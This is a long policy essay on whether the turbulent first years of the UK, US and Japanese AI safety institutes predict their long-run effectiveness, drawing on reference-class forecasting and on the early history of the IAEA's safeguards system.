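# What the early histories of nuclear, aviation and climate bodies say about judging AI safety institutes

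## The question and the terms needed to answer it

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study the risks they pose. The United Kingdom and the United States set up the first two in November 2023, and Japan, South Korea and others followed. Most of the institutes have no regulatory powers. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, notes that the earliest institutes cannot impose penalties or order a developer to pause a release. Their influence comes from their technical skill and the access AI companies choose to give them.

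In three years the British body (the UK institute) has changed its name once, while the American one (the US center) has changed its name twice and lost a director after three months in the post, as Stanciuc reported in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). Losing a director, a name or part of a mission this early might be a reason to expect an institute to be weak decades from now, or it might be how most such bodies begin.

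We can compare the early years of four older cases with what happened later. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, helps states use civilian nuclear technology and inspects their facilities for signs that they are diverting material to weapons. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has licensed and inspected American civilian reactors since 1975. Aviation regulators, above all the US Federal Aviation Administration and its predecessors, certify aircraft and enforce the rules for flying them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations bodies created in 1988, assesses climate research for governments and has no power over what they do with it.

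Writers on AI already use most of these bodies as models. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey, finds that scholars borrow from the IAEA, the IPCC and the UN's civil aviation agency. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) draws lessons from five international security agreements, and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) tabulates lessons from bodies in other sectors. These works are mostly about how to design a future AI body rather than whether a bad start predicts a bad agency. A search found no published study that codes the four cases and the institutes on the same variables. The comparison here therefore draws on separate histories and requires judgment calls.

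### The inside view and the outside view

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished two ways of making a forecast: the inside view, which starts from the details of the case at hand, and the outside view, which starts from what happened in similar cases. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman describes how he stumbled on the difference. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of work, he asked each member to write down how long a finished draft would take. The answers clustered around two years, but the book took eight more. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how comparable teams had fared. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Yet his own estimate a few minutes earlier had been as optimistic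 as everyone else's.

Those comparable teams formed a reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the new one. The 40 percent was a base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurs in the class. The forecaster starts from the base rate and adjusts it for what is special about the case. Fox rated the team a little below average, so its odds were a little worse than the base rate. Kahneman calls the accuracy of this outside forecast a fluke, and his general case for the method depends on the forecaster having chosen the reference class properly.

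Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, illustrate how far to adjust a forecast with a publisher who guesses a novel's sales from a first impression of the manuscript. The best guess is the average for books of its type if past impressions had nothing to do with sales, and the impression itself if they predicted sales perfectly. Almost every real case lies in between, and the weaker the link, the closer the forecast should stay to the average. People tend to ignore this and make forecasts as extreme as their impressions. The right forecast for an institute with three bad years behind it likewise depends on how closely the early and late records of such bodies are related, which details about those three years cannot show.

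### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule gives the adjustment a precise form. It is simplest in odds, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so that a probability of two thirds is odds of 2 to 1. Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Bayesian Updating*, a set of course notes from MIT, give the rule as

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

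Let E stand for the hypothesis that a body does its central task well decades later, and T for the evidence that it went through early turbulence. Then

O(E | T) = [P(T | E) / P(T | not E)] × O(E).

The last term is the base rate expressed as odds. The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of early turbulence in a body that turns out well divided by its probability in one that turns out badly. Turbulence is a good sign if this ratio is above 1, a bad sign if it is below 1, and uninformative if it is exactly 1, because the posterior odds then equal the prior odds.

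The denominator is hard to estimate because doing so requires data on bodies that turned out badly, and a list of famous agencies that lasted will include few of them (survivorship bias). Examples of successful agencies with poor first years do not help by themselves, because the failures may have had poor first years just as often.

The ratio also cannot replace the base rate. Orloff and Bloom give the example of Marfan syndrome, a disease of connective tissue. In their illustrative figures, certain eye problems are ten times as common among people with the disease as among people without it, which makes them strong evidence of it. But only 1 person in 15,000 has the disease, so someone with the eye problems is still very unlikely to have it.

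Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent of one another given the hypothesis. A change of government, for example, may bring a new director, a new name and a narrower mission within a few months. Treating these as three separate warnings would count the change of government three times.

### What counts as trouble and what counts as success

Kahneman and Tversky noticed that cases that look too different to compare can become comparable when measured differently. For example, the costs of developing two unrelated technologies have little in common, but the percentages by which the projects went over budget may be comparable. A nuclear inspectorate in Vienna and an AI test laboratory in London also need common measures, and the terms below are general enough to fit both.

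Early turbulence means a loss of leaders, budget, independence, access or public trust during a body's formative period, its first ten years of operation. Examples include a director quitting early (but not an orderly retirement), a funding cut, or a minister pressing staff to change a finding. Access means being able to see what the body needs for its work, such as reactors and fuel stores for a nuclear inspector or unreleased models for an AI institute. The institutes have completed only about three of their ten years, so a count of their troubles will look low compared with another body's count over a full decade.

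A mandate shift is a change in a body's tasks or powers. A new name alone does not count, because names and mandates sometimes change separately. The political scientist Julia Gray notes that successive schemes for Central American integration went through three names with hardly any change in members or mandate (Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*). At the US center, name and tasks changed together. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the center, announced the first new name along with a role as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI (NIST, 2025). For the UK institute, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) counts two shifts in 15 months: a move from broad safety to narrower national security concerns, then the formal adoption of that focus under the new name. Under this definition, the second looks more like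 a renaming to reflect the first. A mandate shift can also add powers, so it belongs in a separate column from turbulence.

A dual mandate is a duty both to promote a technology and to guard against its dangers. The IAEA has had one from the start. Röhrlich's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* traces it to President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal, which presented the agency as a way to share civilian nuclear technology while keeping weapons from spreading. The US center now has something close to a dual mandate. NIST's page on the center under its current name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists two relevant tasks: evaluating cyber, biological and chemical risks, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. The second task promotes a national industry more than a technology,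 but it could create the same kind of conflict.

Long-run effectiveness is how well a body does its central task decades after its founding. The IAEA's inspectors are meant to detect the diversion of nuclear material, the NRC to keep reactors safe, aviation regulators to keep flying safe, and the IPCC to give governments an accurate account of climate science. The AI safety institutes' task would be to find dangerous properties of AI models early enough for somebody to act on them. Real-world outcomes are an imperfect measure of effectiveness. Aircraft engines, for example, would probably have become more reliable even under a mediocre regulator.

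Effectiveness is easy to confuse with survival, which only requires that a body still exists, and with activity, which requires that it still holds meetings and publishes things. Kahneman's team survived and stayed active long enough to finish its textbook, but nobody ever used it. Gray drew a similar distinction among international economic organisations from 1950 onward, counting one as alive if it met at least once a year and made some progress toward its stated goals. About 52 percent were alive, around 10 percent were dead, and nearly 38 percent were what Gray calls zombies, with open offices and regular meetings but little progress. Even the living ones varied widely in effectiveness, so 52 percent is better read as an upper limit on the success rate.

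The share of organizations that have died depends on the reference class. *Death of international organizations*, which covers intergovernmental bodies of all kinds from 1815 to 2015, reports that more than a third have died, over three times Gray's share. The longer period and wider range of bodies may explain much of the gap. Neither sample includes national agencies such as the NRC or the UK institute.

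Some organisations also fail at one task and succeed at another. In Gray's account, the Economic Community of West African States, founded in 1975 to integrate its members' trade, achieved little integration, but it turned to security in 1990 and now has what many regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping machinery. Anyone judging a body whose mandate has shifted therefore has to specify which task they are judging it on.

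### Three readings of a bad start

An optimist can argue that early trouble is normal and is weak evidence of an agency's quality. New technical bodies start without precedents or settled powers, and the politicians who wanted them leave office. Some early weaknesses reflect what states would accept at the time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that the IAEA's first guidelines for safeguards, its system of accounting and inspection, covered only research reactors and small power reactors, whereas today's are extensive and intrusive. (It adds that 178 of 193 UN members belong to the agency, which is better evidence of acceptance than of an ability to catch cheats.) Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, argues that even an organisation that does little but convene may preserve the legal authority and institutional memory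 it needs to adapt when politics changes. *Life, Death, Inertia, Change* (2020) concludes that the setbacks many international organisations were then suffering look less extraordinary when compared with the whole life spans of such organisations. In terms of Bayes' rule, the optimist claims that good and bad agencies have rough beginnings about equally often, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

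The pessimist replies that the conditions of an organisation's founding have lasting effects. Organisation theorists call this imprinting, an idea from the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe. According to the summary of *Imprinting* in The Palgrave Encyclopedia of Strategic Management, organisations take on traits typical of their surroundings at the time of founding, and those founded in the same period and region stay disproportionately alike. Gray's results suggest how this could happen. The organisations that stayed vital tended to have secretariats that could attract good staff and make policy with some autonomy, and states' early choices, including the host city, affected both. A testing institute depends heavily on a few specialists who could work elsewhere. If a purge or a change of mission drives them out in year two, their replacements may build a body that avoids awkward findings,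 and companies may get used to giving it less. The likelihood ratio would then be well below 1.

This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Gray studied location and autonomy, not the loss of directors, and found associations among economic organisations. Imprinting could also have the opposite effect, because a body that survives an early fight over its independence might keep the habit of fighting for it.

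A sceptic rejects both answers because the cases are too few or too different to support either. Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate it with a rodeo at which only 10 of 1,000 people paid for admission. Of the 10 former Boy Scouts there, 9 paid, and of the 3 Canadians, 2 did. Alfred is a Canadian former Boy Scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99 percent if he is classed with the crowd, 10 percent with the Scouts and about 33 percent with the Canadians. He is the only Canadian former Scout there, so that class provides no data. The UK institute also belongs to several classes, as a national agency, an adviser without regulatory powers and a response to a feared technology, but few bodies besides the other institutes share all its important features. Roth and Tolbert argue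 that the problem eases for someone who makes a great many predictions at once, but there are only a handful of institutes to make predictions about. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) also concedes that the practical side of the problem remains.

The problem is worse for long-term forecasts. Kahneman and Tversky remark that these always lack directly relevant statistics because the outcomes that matter lie in the distant future, and they give the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 as an example of an essentially unique problem. The sceptic's doubt also applies to the base rate as well as the likelihood ratio, because if no reference class is good enough to show what turbulence predicts, it is hard to see where the base rate would come from.

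But someone who rejects comparison still has to form an expectation, and has only the inside view to base it on. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) found that decision makers strongly tend to treat their problems as unique, and Kahneman and Tversky observed that knowing a case well makes statistics about other cases seem irrelevant even when they are not. So the sceptic needs to explain why a given difference matters for this particular outcome. Private control of the technology is a good candidate. Röhrlich notes that states held most of the risky nuclear technology in the 1950s, while industry drives AI. An institute without legal powers cannot order a company to restore access it has withdrawn. The novelty of AI is a weaker candidate, since by Röhrlich's account the future of nuclear energy looked just as uncertain to the IAEA's founders.

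## The AI safety institutes' first three years

The two oldest institutes, in the UK and the US, began in the same month. The UK institute is a research organisation inside a government department, and the US center is part of NIST, within the Commerce Department. Neither has a statute of its own, so ministers and officials can rename it, redirect it or replace its head without asking a legislature. Both have relied from the start on AI companies volunteering their models for testing. Three years later, the UK institute has more money and more tasks than it began with. The US center has no permanent director and has stopped publishing evaluations.

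### The UK institute's money, staff and leaders

The UK institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023 with £100 million in initial funding. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair that June. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety. Ollie Ilott, the institute's first director, heads a newer, separate AI Taskforce in the Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

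As of June 2026, the AI Security Institute reported funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. It also had priority use of public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion and more than £15 million for research grants. On 24 October 2026, the government promised it another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). This would raise the institute's annual budget by about 60 percent if spread over three years, or almost triple it if provided in a single year.

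The leadership has been less steady than the funding. By June 2026 the interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ. Henry de Zoete was director by September and shared the title with Nate Burnikell by November. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, who had helped to found the institute and build its research programme, stepped back at the end of September for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) shows that she stayed on in an advisory role. Her change of role was therefore an orderly handover rather than early turbulence, but the institute still lost a full-time technical leader at an awkward time.

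### What the 2025 renaming changed in practice

In February 2025 the UK government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name. Thian, in *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, read this as a move away from building reliable and ethical AI and towards fighting crime and security threats. This reading had some support, since the institute gained a team to study criminal misuse and the government said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. ADS Group, a defence and aerospace trade association, reported in *UK AI Security Institute established* that the institute would also cooperate more closely with the National Cyber Security Centre and other security bodies.

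Most of the institute's work appears to have continued after the renaming, with a small shift in mandate. Its research programme of June 2026 includes cyber misuse, but also alignment (whether AI systems behave as people intend) and control (how to oversee systems that may not). Other researchers there study whether models could copy themselves, carry out AI research unaided or manipulate people. The institute's study of what makes conversational AI persuasive appeared in *Science*. If the institute had given up safety for crime-fighting, it would probably have dropped several of these topics.

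The AI Security Institute publishes much of this work. In one recent comparison, it found that the best openly downloadable models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A developer cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, so the gap is roughly the time defenders have to prepare. The institute also gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, which several other national institutes use.

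Its largest outside research programme, the Alignment Project, has more than £27 million in funding. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that £5.6 million of this came from OpenAI, whose models the institute tests. The money goes to outside researchers and is small next to the institute's own budget, so it is unlikely to influence test results. But it is another way the institute depends on the goodwill of the companies it examines.

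### The interruption of access in autumn 2026

The institute depends on companies most of all for access to their models. Companies have let it test leading models before release, which gives them a chance to fix the problems it finds. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute has no legal power to require this access and that only legislation could give it that power.

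The arrangement broke down in September 2026. Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute and announced that only a set of US organisations could use it. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes the institute's lack of access to these three models as its second setback in a month.

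This time the US government was the cause. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until American officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems first, and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model "because they’re American companies". A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg, which also reported that the US government had stopped Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

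The administration then changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give the institute early access, a story also carried by The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned after 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The gap was probably longer for Anthropic, because it had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the Politico report appeared. The reversal permits companies to share their models but doesn't require them to.

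It is hard to say how much damage this did. The institute also tests models after launch, so it could still examine any model on general release. But by then users would already be exposed to any fault it found, and it could not test a model this way if access was restricted to American organisations.

The episode also complicates the usual remedy of giving the institute legal powers. A British law could deal with a company that no longer wanted to cooperate, but it would be much less useful against a foreign government, because a company with instructions from Washington would then face conflicting orders. The day after the Telegraph report, the AI minister promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026), but it would be harder to make a law that binds American firms than to promise one.

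### The directors' letter to the Prime Minister

On 29 November 2026, the day before Prime Minister Andy Burnham was due to appear before a committee of MPs, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) warned him about the pace of AI development. Burnham read out two passages, and *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), by one of the MPs who questioned him, includes a transcript. In the first, the institute's directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence of this speeding up development. They called it highly uncertain how far the process would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement (recursive self-improvement). In the second, they said they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that capabilities could advance faster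 than people's ability to oversee and control them.

The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also quotes the directors as writing in the letter that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems. The article also attributes to the letter the statement that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", but in the transcript those words are Burnham's own gloss, and the directors' wording was more cautious. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, likewise gives reasons why progress might slow down as well as speed up.

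Burnham immediately announced a cabinet committee on AI and four principles for an international agreement, one of which is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. The institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to AI companies (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

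The episode shows that the institute can get a technical warning to the head of government and have him repeat it in public within a day. I would not conclude much more from it, because the warning suited him.

The letter is weak evidence of the institute's independence. Burnham told the MPs that he had already heard similar worries from the leading laboratories, and his office says that he asked the institute to publish the letter. A finding that embarrassed the government would be a harder test of the institute's independence.

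### The US center: a new mission and a vacant post

The Commerce Department created the US center in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, and Congress set aside up to $10 million for it the following March. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, took over in February 2024. That August, the center signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models before and after release. Late in the year, it and the UK institute published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Kelly left in February 2025, soon after President Trump returned to office.

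The center's mission changed in June 2025, when it was renamed for the first time. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The center kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its evaluations of national security risks. NIST now also expects it to compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors in foreign models and help secure American dominance of international standards.

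The second renaming, in autumn 2026, changed much less. It replaced "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for the technology. The center's list of tasks is almost the same as in June 2025, with the same substitution.

In April 2026, between the center's two renamings, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as its director and dropped him within days. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News, says that the department hired and then fired him, whereas Mitchell's account from the time says he was still going through onboarding. The department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. Anthropic was in a public dispute with the administration over military use of its models, which may explain the decision, but no official has said so.

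The department gave the job to Chris Fall, a former Energy Department science official, who resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then also became acting head of the center. Axios reported in *Scoop* that, according to a Commerce official, Fall's appointment had always been temporary and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. If so, his departure is a weaker sign of trouble than it looks. A stronger sign is that the center still had no permanent director in early November.

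The center's budget is still $10 million a year, which ABC News estimates is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The center now has to keep up with far more capable models on the same money. OpenAI has urged policymakers to increase its funding.

The center's independence is also in doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead officials to soften or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. The evidence for the arrangement is thin, because both former officials spoke anonymously and the White House did not answer specific questions about it.

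A statute could set the center's duties and make such arrangements harder to introduce quietly. Congress considered two bills in 2024 that would have created one, the Future of AI Innovation Act in the Senate and the AI Advancement and Reliability Act in the House. Both cleared committee, but neither passed before that Congress ended in January 2025. The center still operates under the Commerce Department's general authority.

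### When the US center stopped publishing

ABC News reports that the center has stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking in August 2026 why it had suddenly stopped releasing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. The halt therefore began no later than that month.

The earliest possible date is less certain. NIST's page for the center features an assessment of GLM-5.2, an openly downloadable model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. The center must have completed the assessment after that date. The assessment's title still uses the abbreviation CAISI, which suggests that it came out before the autumn renaming. If this was the last report before a complete halt, the halt began between mid-June and August.

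The halt may also have applied only to American models, with the center continuing to publish results on Chinese ones, as it did with an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. That would fit its post-2025 mission, and it would reconcile the GLM-5.2 assessment with the questions from Congress even if the assessment came out in August or later. But the Associated Press did not specify which systems the missing reports covered, so the public record does not show whether the halt was limited in this way.

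Some of the center's work still reaches the public through a private partner. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first product of an agreement that Scale and the center announced in February 2025. Scale tested about 30 models and found that they usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous. This research is useful, and the government chose chemistry as the subject, but it is no substitute for the center publishing its own judgment of a particular model.

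The center may still be testing models despite its silence. The White House's request in September implied that some part of the US government was examining new models before anyone abroad could. If the center is doing that work, it may have better access than ever, but outsiders would have no way to judge how well it uses that access.

### Japan's institute and the international network

Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry, with Akiko Murakami as director. It has mostly produced guidance, including September 2024 guides to safety evaluation and to red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). It cannot force companies to hand over models, and Japan's AI law of May 2025 contains no penalties. The institute kept "safety" in its name when the British and American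 bodies dropped the word. The renamings may reflect politics in London and Washington more than differences in the work, since all three bodies are interested in how to test models.

The institutes also work together through a network, which governments agreed to form in Seoul in May 2024 and launched in San Francisco that November with nine countries and the European Union. The United States was its first chair. In December 2025 the members renamed it from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. This was mainly a change of label, since the members had already been comparing test methods and running joint exercises. The network has no powers over its members or over companies.

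### New names and new tasks

The table sorts the main events since 2025 by whether they changed a body's name, changed its tasks or count as early turbulence.

| Date | Event | New name | New tasks | Early turbulence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | UK institute becomes the AI Security Institute | Yes | Slightly: crime added, bias excluded | No |
| February 2025 | First US director leaves | No | No | Yes: leadership |
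| June 2025 | US center becomes CAISI | Yes | Yes: industry contact, foreign models, opposition to foreign rules | No |
| December 2025 | International network changes its name | Yes | Hardly | No |
| April to July 2026 | US center loses two directors | No | No | Yes: leadership |
| By August 2026 | US center stops publishing evaluations | No | Not formally | Probably: public trust |
| September to October 2026 | UK institute loses and regains early access | No | No | Yes: access |
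| Autumn 2026 | US center becomes CAISSI | Yes | Hardly | No |
| Autumn 2026 | US center's staff report informally to the White House | No | Not formally | Yes, if the account is right: independence |
| October to November 2026 | UK institute takes on international standards | No | Yes: standards, help for other countries | No |

A change in an institute's name is a poor guide to changes in its work. Four of the ten events included a renaming, and only the American one, in June 2025, came with a substantial change of mission. The UK institute kept its name through the largest recent change to its work.

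The American entries are also better treated as one or two political shocks than as half a dozen separate failures. The first director's departure, the new mission and the first new name all followed the change of administration in January 2025, and the later vacancy and reporting line came under the same president. The UK institute kept its funding and most of its programme through two political changes, a new governing party in July 2024 and a new prime minister two years later. Burnham publicly credited Sunak, from the rival party, with founding the institute.

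### Whether the institutes have been effective

Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the UK institute "highly effective". They say it has identified dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, attracted skilled people to government despite lower pay, and produced tools that safety organisations elsewhere have adopted. They add that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

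The vulnerabilities are the strongest part of this case, because finding dangerous properties early is the institute's central task. But the figure comes from the annual report of the institute's parent department, and a count does not show how serious the flaws were or whether the developers fixed them. Good recruitment is a means to effectiveness, and imitation by other countries mostly shows that the institute is well regarded.

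The case against the institute is mainly about its limited access and powers, and less about the quality of its work. It sees only what companies and, lately, the US government allow. Even its own directors doubt that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, and the institute cannot delay a release while somebody develops better ones. Anyone who thinks a safety body should be able to stop a dangerous product will therefore find it inadequate, however good its tests are. If its job is only to inform governments, the letter of November 2026 is evidence that it does so.

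More tasks could also weaken the institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching its technical staff, but they would also like it to help build up Britain's AI assurance industry, the firms that check AI systems for customers. They concede that this would need a deliberate political decision to widen its mandate. The new role could also give the institute something like a dual mandate, since it would be promoting an industry whose standards it helped to set. Two weeks after their article appeared, Burnham offered the institute's services to foreign governments and AI companies. The same hundred or so specialists will presumably have to do much of that work.

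The case for the US center is weaker. It survived a change of president that could easily have ended it, kept its agreements with developers as part of its mission, and continued assessing Chinese models at least into the summer of 2026. But it has a small budget and no permanent director, and it no longer publishes the evaluations that outsiders could use to judge it. It may be doing excellent work in private. Congress, which would have to decide whether to establish it in law and give it more money, was still asking in August why the reports had stopped.

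## The International Atomic Energy Agency: weak beginnings and later inspection powers

On 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly a new agency that would move nuclear material from weapons to peaceful use. The proposal became known as Atoms for Peace, and the IAEA opened in Vienna four years later. In *Looking back*, an article for the agency's thirtieth anniversary, David Fischer lists four tasks that Eisenhower had in mind and judges that by 1957 "not one of the four was in early prospect". Fischer had little reason to be harsh, since he had helped to negotiate the IAEA Statute, the agency's founding treaty, and worked there from 1957 to 1981.

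### Why the original plan failed

The agency's main purpose was disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union would hand over fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb, until neither had enough left for a decisive attack. The United States pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20. Between 1952 and 1960 the American arsenal grew from 1,200 to 18,700 warheads. Fischer, in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997), calls the scheme a technical fix that could not work until both governments had decided to disarm.

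Eisenhower also wanted the agency to supply nuclear material to countries short of electricity. But nuclear power was not yet competitive and uranium was plentiful, so the agency would have had few customers. It was also supposed to ensure that nobody put the material to military use, but in 1957 it had no safeguards system and nothing to inspect. Its remaining task was to collect and share nuclear information worldwide, but a UN conference in Geneva had already made almost all of it public in 1955.

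The staff instead gave technical assistance to developing countries and promoted radioisotopes, which have uses in medicine and farming. Fischer points out that the Statute mentions neither activity, and that these were hardly the reasons governments set up the agency.

### A hostile board and a rival inspectorate

The member states on the agency's Board of Governors fought over almost everything. Ralph Bunche, a senior UN official, said the Cold War raged more fiercely on the board than at the UN. The board met 84 times between October 1957 and June 1958, and it took 25 meetings to discuss hiring the first staff of a safeguards division that the member states had already approved.

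The choice of director made things worse. Many delegations had expected a scientist from a neutral country, but the United States insisted on Sterling Cole, a Republican congressman with little experience of diplomacy. The Soviet Union recorded its objection without forcing a vote. The quarrel limited Cole's independence, because the board then made him report in writing every two months on a secretariat that had so far done very little. The agency's leadership was still stable, as Cole served his full four-year term and his Swedish successor, Sigvard Eklund, stayed for twenty years.

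A 1958 agreement between the United States and the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM), the nuclear body of six Western European states, did more damage. The United States agreed to supply reactors and fuel and to let EURATOM inspect its own members. Western Europe was the only region outside North America and the Soviet Union with large-scale nuclear energy plans. Cole protested by telegram to Eisenhower, and the American representative on the board warned that without a compromise "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished". According to Fischer, the State Department cared more about binding West Germany into a stable Western Europe. EURATOM also had a working safeguards system, which the IAEA lacked.

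The agreement took effect in February 1959 and kept IAEA inspectors out of most of Western Europe for almost two decades. The Soviet Union distrusted the West German nuclear industry more than any other, and under the agreement it could not monitor that industry even through an international body. It therefore had no reason to help strengthen the agency's safeguards, and sided with India and other critics of them. Elsewhere, too, the United States preferred to supply nuclear technology through bilateral deals, which let it choose its partners and apply its own safeguards.

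### Inspecting one reactor at a time

The agency's first safeguards covered a single Japanese research reactor, for which Canada had in effect donated the uranium. The board approved them in January 1959 after several days of argument. To avoid repeating the argument for every shipment, the secretariat drafted general rules, which the board adopted in January 1961 over Indian and Soviet opposition. The rules are known by their document number, INFCIRC/26, short for "information circular 26".

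INFCIRC/26 applied to reactors with a heat output of up to 100 megawatts, which in practice meant research and experimental reactors. It covered only the reactors and fuel that a state had agreed to place under safeguards, often because the supplier required it. Inspectors had no right to look at anything else in the country.

Even at those reactors, inspectors had limited freedom. Under rules from June 1961, a state could reject any inspector. It was entitled to at least a week's notice of a routine inspection, including the inspectors' names and the items they would examine. It could also choose their route and send its own officials with them. Many governments were shocked at the idea of letting foreigners into what were then their most advanced laboratories. The first inspection under the system took place in 1962, at a Norwegian research reactor that produced almost no power.

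The Soviet position changed in June 1963, when the Soviet governor, Vassily Emelyanov, voted to extend safeguards to reactors of any size. He told a surprised board that his country had always considered safeguards the agency's most important task. Fischer reports several explanations, including better relations with the United States after the Cuban missile crisis and Soviet regret at having helped China towards a bomb, but he thinks the underlying cause was fear of West Germany's growing nuclear programme. Reyes (2024), in *Inspectors for Peace by Elisabeth Roehrlich*, a review of a more recent history of the agency, complains that the Soviet change still needs a fuller explanation. None of the proposed causes has much to do with how well the agency was working.

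With both superpowers in favour, the system grew quickly. In 1964 the board gave final approval to extending it to large reactors, and in 1965 it replaced INFCIRC/26 with a clearer set of rules, INFCIRC/66. Revisions extended the rules to reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel, in 1966 and to fuel fabrication plants in 1968. The United States also began insisting that its bilateral partners accept IAEA inspectors in place of American ones. Every partner except Japan objected at first, but they still needed American supplies. By June 1970 the board had approved agreements with 32 states, covering 78 research and power reactors.

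INFCIRC/66 let inspectors into more kinds of plant, but they could still see only what a state had put under safeguards. India's first nuclear test, in May 1974, showed how little this might reveal. Two IAEA inspectors were asleep in an Indian hotel when it happened. According to Reyes, one of them, Dimitri Perricos, learned of the test from the newspapers after noticing that people in the hotel were smirking at him.

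### Auditing a whole country

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in March 1970. It recognised five nuclear-weapon states and required all other members to give up nuclear weapons and accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. The agency was to enforce these safeguards but had no part in writing the treaty. A disarmament committee in Geneva negotiated it, and the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts there.

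The agency did help to shape the safeguards themselves. Its secretariat drafted a model agreement, and a committee of 48 states turned this into INFCIRC/153 between June 1970 and March 1971. Under INFCIRC/153, a state declares all its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it. The accounts divide the material among "material balance areas", such as a plant or part of one, and inspectors check them with their own measurements. For each area they calculate

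material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock.

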